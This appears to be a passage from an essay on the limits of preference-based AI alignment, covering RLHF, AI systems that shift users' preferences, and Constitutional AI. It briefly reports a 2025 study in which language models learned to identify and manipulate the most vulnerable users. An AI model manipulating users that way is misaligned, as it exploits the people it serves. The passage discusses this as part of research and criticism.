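They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which draws on their argument, treats raters' choices as judgements of whether a reply meets a standard in a particular context, so a rater who picks the more harmless reply may have enjoyed the other one more. The mathematics of reward learning could stay the same, but the reward would measure how well a reply meets the standard.

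Defenders of preferences can answer some of these objections. A patient who demands antibiotics for a virus wants to get well but is wrong about the drug. If we separate facts from utilities, as the prenatal testing program did, we can correct the patient's belief and still act on the wish to get well. Harsanyi similarly counted only "true" preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully, and he excluded sadism, envy and malice. But somebody then has to decide what careful reasoning would conclude and which wishes are malicious, and they can't work that out from the preferences alone.

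Preference data also leaves out people who could be harmed by a response but are neither users nor raters. If a user asks for help harassing a neighbour, adding up everyone's utilities would probably count against helping, but the data doesn't include the neighbour's preferences.

### Preferences that the system can change

Preferences change over time, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* notes that RLHF trains on a snapshot of them. Regular retraining would keep the snapshot current, but it would worsen the problem that the system can influence the preferences it is trained to satisfy.

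Suppose a student values an hour of study at 3 and an hour of videos at 1. An app can recommend ten hours of either. If it recommends videos, the student's tastes will first shift, so that they value an hour of videos at 5 and an hour of study at 0.

| Values used to judge the result | Ten hours of study | Ten hours of videos |
|---|---|---|
| The student's original values | 30 | 10 |
| The values the student has at the time | 30 | 50 |
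| The values the student would have after the shift | 0 | 50 |

An app that maximises the student's satisfaction at the time will change the student. Always using the student's original values would avoid this, but the app would then also resist changes the student might welcome, such as learning to like opera. We could require the approval of both the earlier and the later self, but then the app could hardly recommend anything that shapes a person's tastes.

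Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled changing preferences in 2024 with an MDP in which the person's reward function is part of the state and the system's actions can change it. They compared eight definitions of alignment. Each one either allowed influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious to be useful. More accurate inference wouldn't help, since the model already treats the person's values as known exactly at every point.

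The problem has already appeared in language models. Horwitz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues in which models learned to identify and manipulate the small fraction of users who were most vulnerable.

### What written principles add

Developers can also write down the standards a model should follow. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model makes many of the comparisons between replies, guided by a written list of principles. Unlike a reward formula, which a program can compute, these principles are in ordinary language, so a model has to interpret them.

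Written principles can cover considerations that preference comparisons leave out. They can protect the neighbour who never rates a reply, require a chatbot to mention Pell Grants even if most users skip them, or forbid it to shape users' tastes for its own benefit. People outside the company can also read and criticise the principles.

But most of the choices in this section arise again when principles take the place of people. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so their proofs apply to principles as well as to people. A reply can get a higher reward than another that is more helpful and less toxic. The problem with paraphrases can also return. If whoever writes the principles splits "avoid harm" into five principles and leaves "be helpful" as one, a method that counts principles equally gives avoiding harm five votes and helpfulness one.

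Principles also conflict. A list that includes "respect privacy" and "help prevent violence" doesn't determine what to do when a worried parent asks how to read a teenager's messages. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody has to use discretion in such cases. If a model resolves them, the result depends partly on its earlier training, so people can't fully predict what the system will do from the principles alone.

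Asking the public to write the principles makes the process more legitimate, but the organisers still have to make choices. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. The organisers decided whom to invite, how to merge similar proposals and how much agreement a principle needed. Halpern and colleagues therefore regard a constitution as another product of preference aggregation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' negotiated standards have the same problem, because someone has to decide what happens if the people affected disagree.
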